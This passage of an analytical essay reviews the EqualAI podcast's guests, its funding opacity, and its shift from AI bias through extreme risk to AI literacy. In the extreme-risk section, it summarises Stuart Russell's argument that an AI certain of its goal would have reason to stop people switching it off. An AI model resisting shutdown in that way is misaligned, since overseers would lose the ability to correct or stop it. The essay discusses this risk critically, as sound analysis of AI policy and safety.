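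It is also unclear who funds EqualAI. In the notes to its 2025 year-end episode, EqualAI (2025) thanked no donors by name and referred only to "partners across industry, government, and civil society". The notes to the company interviews don't name any funders or give the price of the Badge Program. US charities file public tax returns, but these normally leave out donors' names. LoCascio's role in founding EqualAI doesn't prove that LivePerson funds it, nor does a guest's place on the course prove that the guest's employer paid for the interview. EqualAI could settle much of this by publishing its donors' names and what companies pay.

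### Were companies asked about their failures?

Vogel had good reason to interview people close to her organization, because practitioners know things that outside critics don't. Holcroft could explain how to set up an ethics board in a large company, which few academics have done. Executives may also speak more openly to someone they trust. But these reasons make the interviews more useful as advice than as evidence. An executive can describe a review process accurately and still have strong reasons not to mention a product it failed to stop, and companies with the worst practices are unlikely to send anyone to be interviewed.

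None of the notes for the company interviews discussed here describes Vogel pressing a guest on a specific failure by the guest's employer, though she had opportunities. A month before Walker's interview, Google had released a promotional video that made its new Gemini model look faster and more fluent than it was. The notes for that episode, which lasted only 21 minutes, mention Gemini's launch but not the video. Two months before Scale AI's Vijay Karunamurthy came on to discuss the role of humans in AI, *The Washington Post* had reported complaints from workers in the Philippines that the company's platform had delayed or withheld their pay. The notes for his interview don't mention those complaints.

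The podcast also hosted critics of large companies. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until Google fired her in February 2021, was a guest in May 2022, two months after Gennai. The notes mention her work at Google but not her firing.

Bradley's interview seems to have been one of the franker ones. He compared bias in AI to rat poison in breakfast cereal and asked how much people should tolerate. The question is useful because no company can remove every error, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable and for whom. But judging by the notes, he asked it about AI in general, not a particular LivePerson product.

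The December 2022 interview with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela probably came closest to being about a company's failure. He had led responsible AI work at Facebook, but by then he had left and was at LinkedIn. In 2021 the journalist Karen Hao had reported that Facebook steered his team towards work on bias and away from misinformation, where solutions might have slowed the company's growth. Facebook disputed her account. The show's notes link to a public conversation between Hao and Candela, so listeners could at least find the criticism.

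## How the show's questions changed, from bias to AI literacy

In the podcast's first two years, guests often talked about AI bias against people. Vogel later asked several guests whether AI might become dangerous to everyone. By 2025, guests were more likely to talk about people who didn't know how to use AI than about bias.

These periods overlap. Alex Kotran, who runs a nonprofit that teaches people about AI, discussed AI literacy in October 2021, and the civil rights advocate K.J. Bagchi was a guest as late as April 2024. But the show's emphasis changed a great deal. The words "bias", "discrimination" and "civil rights" do not appear in Vogel's notes to the 25 episodes from January 2025 to April 2026.

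### Bias

Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, came on the show in March 2022. He explained how he came to co-author a 2019 *Science* study of an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as more frequent contact with nurses.

The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Suppose two patients both have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One sees doctors regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get time off work for appointments and costs $7,000. The algorithm would give the first patient a higher score, which might be an accurate prediction of cost but would be wrong as a measure of need, because the two are equally ill.

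Black patients in the study had lower medical costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had worse access to care. The algorithm therefore underestimated their needs, even though its developer gave it no information about race. At the score where the hospital automatically flagged patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

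To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those flagged rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure depends on measuring health by the number of chronic conditions. If doctors had missed more illnesses among Black patients, the true gap would be larger.

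About 12% of the patients in the study were Black, and the original algorithm flagged Black patients at a higher rate than white patients. An auditor who compared selection rates, as in the EEOC's four-fifths test, would have seen no sign that it disadvantaged Black patients. The researchers found the problem because they compared the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health. They then worked with the developer and tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

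Obermeyer's notes link to his *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which applies the same approach to other organizations. The playbook advises them to list their algorithms, compare what each one predicts with what they want to know, and retrain or stop using those that fail.

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University and a guest in 2021, has raised the more basic question of whether hiring software measures anything real. In later research, she and her colleagues tested two products that claimed to infer job applicants' personalities. One of them, Crystal, often gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text. A program like this could treat men and women identically and still be useless. Obermeyer's remedy of choosing a better target would not help if résumés contain too little information about personality.

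In May 2022, Margaret Mitchell came on the show to discuss the difference between ethical and responsible AI, and argued for involving a wider range of people in development. Three years earlier she had helped propose *model cards*, short documents in which developers state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. Overall accuracy can hide differences between groups. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time for 90% of its users and 75% of the time for the rest is right about 95% of the time overall.

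(0.9 × 97%) + (0.1 × 75%) = 94.8%

A developer who published only the overall figure would hide the problem. But a model card might not have exposed the flaw in the algorithm Obermeyer studied, because the algorithm might have predicted costs well for both groups. Finding the flaw required asking whether cost was the right thing to predict.

### Extreme risk

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Seven weeks later, Vogel published an interview titled "Are we living in an AGI world?" with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. According to the notes, Russell discussed his concerns about ChatGPT and autonomous weapons, and his idea of a "human compatible" design for AI.

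Russell had set out that idea in a 2019 book. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. He therefore wants machines to be uncertain about what people want and to learn it from them. Suppose an AI assistant is considering an action that has a 60% chance of helping its owner, worth 10 points, and a 40% chance of doing equally serious harm. If it acts without asking, the expected result is:

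(0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2

If it lets the owner stop a harmful action, the result is:

(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

The assistant does better by leaving the owner in control. But this works only if the owner can recognize a harmful action in time, and nobody has shown how to guarantee this kind of uncertainty in a large language model.

On 1 February 2023, Vogel and Kay Firth-Butterfield reported on the Davos meeting in an episode about whether to "hit 'pause' on generative AI". The episode notes don't include their answer. The notes mention the technology's limitations and investors' responsibilities, but also AI that predicts wildfires. The question became much more prominent in March, when Russell and thousands of others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

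Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and the online education company Coursera, was the guest on the January 2024 episode "Should we fear an AI-driven existential crisis?" According to the episode notes, his topics included the likelihood of such a threat and the merits of regulation. Elsewhere, Ng has said that he doesn't see how AI could cause human extinction, and that some companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that would burden their open-source competitors.

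Russell and Ng disagree about whether a model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. Ng compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He wants governments to regulate the uses. Russell thinks a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous in itself, so its developer should have to show it is safe before releasing it.

Russell and Ng took opposite sides in 2024 on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Russell signed a letter supporting it, while Ng argued that it wrongly regulated a technology instead of its applications. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Ng returned to the podcast in April 2025 for an episode called "Open Source Under Threat", in which, according to EqualAI's summary, he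 discussed fears and misconceptions about AI. That October, Russell signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

Ng's approach works well when a product has a clear purpose. A regulator can test software for reading X-rays without deciding whether AI in general is safe. The approach works less well for a general model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or one that takes actions on its own, because the developer may be the only one able to find the danger before release. Russell's approach covers those cases, but developers may be unable to prove that such complicated systems are safe, and small companies would have the most trouble paying to try.

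Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology appeared in March 2024, four months after leaving OpenAI's board in the dispute over its chief executive, Sam Altman. She discussed AI agents, tests of AI systems and the difficulty of regulating a changing technology, according to the notes, which don't mention OpenAI. In a TED talk the next month, she argued that governments should require companies to disclose what they are building and how they manage its risks, let outside auditors check their claims, and collect reports of incidents. These measures would be useful whether Russell or Ng turned out to be right, but stopping a dangerous model would also require someone with the power to act on what the auditors found.

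### AI literacy

The literacy series began on 29 January 2025 with EqualAI's *AI Literacy Series Ep. 1*. In it, Vogel and Rosalind Wiseman promised to explain AI's basics, its limits and the fear surrounding it, and to help listeners turn it "from a concept to a tool". They said the series would also introduce people leading work on AI literacy. By March 2026 it had reached Ep. 15.

Guests had different ideas of what people needed to learn. In EqualAI's *AI Literacy Series Ep. 3*, danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft, urged listeners to ask who designs AI systems, what their limitations are, and what kind of future people are building with them. For boyd, a literate person can question a system as well as operate it. She had also warned in 2018 that media literacy lessons can backfire, because students who learn to doubt every source may end up trusting the wrong ones. Similarly, an AI course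 that only lists chatbots' mistakes might leave people distrustful but no better at telling a good answer from a bad one.

Ng gave more practical advice in April 2025, saying that everyone should learn to code, especially now that AI makes it easier. A shop owner who could never have hired a programmer might now build a simple tool for tracking stock. But as AI does more of the coding, knowing exactly what to ask for and how to check the result probably matters more than knowing a programming language.

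Several guests treated AI literacy as a question of fairness. Susan Gonzales, who runs the nonprofit AIandYou, warned of an "AI divide" that would leave marginalized communities behind. Mason Grimshaw, a data scientist who grew up on a reservation, argued that Indigenous communities need AI skills to keep control of their own data. Angie Cooper of Heartland Forward, an organization that promotes growth in the middle of the country, wanted cheaper high-speed internet and described an AI literacy video game for rural students. The show still covered inequality, but it now focused more on who gets to use AI than on how AI affects people who never chose it.

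Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, appeared in August 2025, two weeks after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. He discussed the plan, the role of Congress and existing legal principles. Vogel's notes describe a shared focus on literacy and on regulation that consumers can understand, but don't record whether he and the hosts disagreed. One possible point of disagreement was a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Thierer had supported and the Senate had rejected 99 to 1 a month before the episode.

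Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advises families about technology, gave the series its clearest discussion of harm. In June 2025 he advised parents to approach conversations about technology with curiosity and empathy, according to EqualAI, and he described the risks to vulnerable young people from AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners. Common Sense Media had concluded that April that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. When Torney returned in March 2026, he also discussed AI toys, safety features and parental controls, some of which only a company can provide.

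In April 2026, Taylor Stockton, the Labor Department's chief innovation officer, described the government's own efforts in EqualAI's *Inside the Department of Labor's Plan to Make American Workers AI-Ready*. He covered an AI literacy framework, apprenticeships that include AI skills, an online hub that tracks how AI is changing jobs, and a course taken by text message. The framework, published that February, covers how AI works, what people use it for, and how to direct it, check its output and use it responsibly.

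Text messages are a sensible way to reach people without a computer or fast internet, but they are less suited to the practice people need to learn to check an AI's answers. Enrollment will show how far the course reaches. To find out whether it works, the department would have to test whether people who finish it spot a chatbot's mistakes better than similar workers who haven't taken it.

### Keith Sonderling's two appearances

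Keith Sonderling appeared in episodes on both bias and AI literacy, and held a different government job each time. In March 2022 he was a commissioner of the EEOC, where he had helped launch an initiative on AI and fairness. The question in the episode's title was whether AI increases or reduces bias in the workplace, and he gave employers guidance on building, buying and using AI for hiring and other personnel decisions.

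By May 2026 he was acting labor secretary. *Work in the AI Age* features his keynote at a reception after EqualAI's summit on AI agents. He wanted to replace a "narrative of fear" with the idea that AI will help people do their jobs. He planned to have one million active apprenticeships and to extend them into office work and technology. His plans also included industry-led training courses and the free text-message course.

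In 2022 employers had to change their behavior so that AI would treat workers fairly, but in 2026 workers had to do most of the changing, by learning new skills that employers helped choose.

The simplest explanation is that Sonderling had moved from the EEOC to the Labor Department, where training workers is one of the main tasks. He was optimistic about AI in both episodes, so they are weak evidence that his opinions changed. But the Labor Department also enforces wage and hour law. In April 2024, under President Biden, it warned that employers could underpay people by relying on software that treats a lack of keystrokes as time off work. Sonderling could have discussed problems like this in his new role, though there is no sign in the notes that he did.

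### Why the questions changed

The notes don't explain the change, so the best evidence is its timing.

Generative AI clearly explains much of the change. In 2021 most people met AI when a bank, employer or website used it on them, and knowing how it worked gave them little control. After ChatGPT, millions of people were writing prompts and deciding whether to believe the answers, so a course in using AI had an obvious purpose. ChatGPT also explains the sudden interest in extreme risk in January 2023. It doesn't explain why bias disappeared from the notes, because employers kept using hiring software. The lawsuit against Workday would have been a good subject for an episode. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed its age discrimination claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action.

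The change of administration fits that disappearance better. The literacy series began nine days after Trump's inauguration, as federal agencies were abandoning work on algorithmic discrimination. The AI Action Plan later promoted AI skills for workers alongside its cuts to NIST's framework. The show depends on access to officials, so EqualAI had good reason to choose a subject they wanted to discuss. But the series was already on its seventh episode when Trump signed his order on AI education on 23 April 2025, so EqualAI was not simply following that order.

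EqualAI also had its own reasons to cover AI literacy. The notes to the first literacy episode link to the organization's AI Literacy Initiative. Vogel's interest in the subject predated the initiative, as the advisory committee she chaired had recommended a national AI literacy effort in late 2023. Later episodes came out of the initiative's events. Vogel recorded one in Chattanooga, where EqualAI had helped bring together about 60 local and state leaders, and Stockton had spoken at an EqualAI event in Arizona before his interview.

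Generative AI and EqualAI's own plans probably explain most of the rise of AI literacy as a topic. The new administration better explains why bias disappeared so completely from the notes, but this is a guess without an account from Vogel or her colleagues.

### What literacy can and cannot do

AI literacy is most useful when the person using the system is also the person at risk. For example, someone who knows that chatbots invent facts can check an answer before relying on it. AI literacy is much less useful when an organization uses AI to make decisions about other people.

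| Harm | What an informed person can do | What someone else has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a refund rule | Check the company's written policy | The company tests and corrects the chatbot |
| A lonely teenager comes to depend on an AI companion | Parents can notice and talk about it | The company changes the product or keeps minors off it |
| Hiring software unfairly rejects an applicant | Complain or sue, if the applicant learns that software was involved | The employer tests the software, and regulators enforce the law |
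| A hospital's algorithm underestimates a patient's needs | Almost nothing | The developer predicts health instead of cost |

The Labor Department's courses would not have improved the scores of the patients in Obermeyer's study, who didn't operate the algorithm and probably didn't know it existed. Teaching people about such systems can still help indirectly, since voters who understand them may demand notice and a right to appeal. But that takes time, and a patient who misses out on care this year needs the hospital to fix the algorithm now.

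Teaching the people who choose these systems could do more. A hospital manager who had learned to ask what a risk score predicts might have caught the problem before buying the software. The show also covered this kind of education in October 2021, when Meg King described the Wilson Center's technology training for congressional and executive branch staff, and in July 2024, when Russell Wald of Stanford argued for teaching policymakers about AI.
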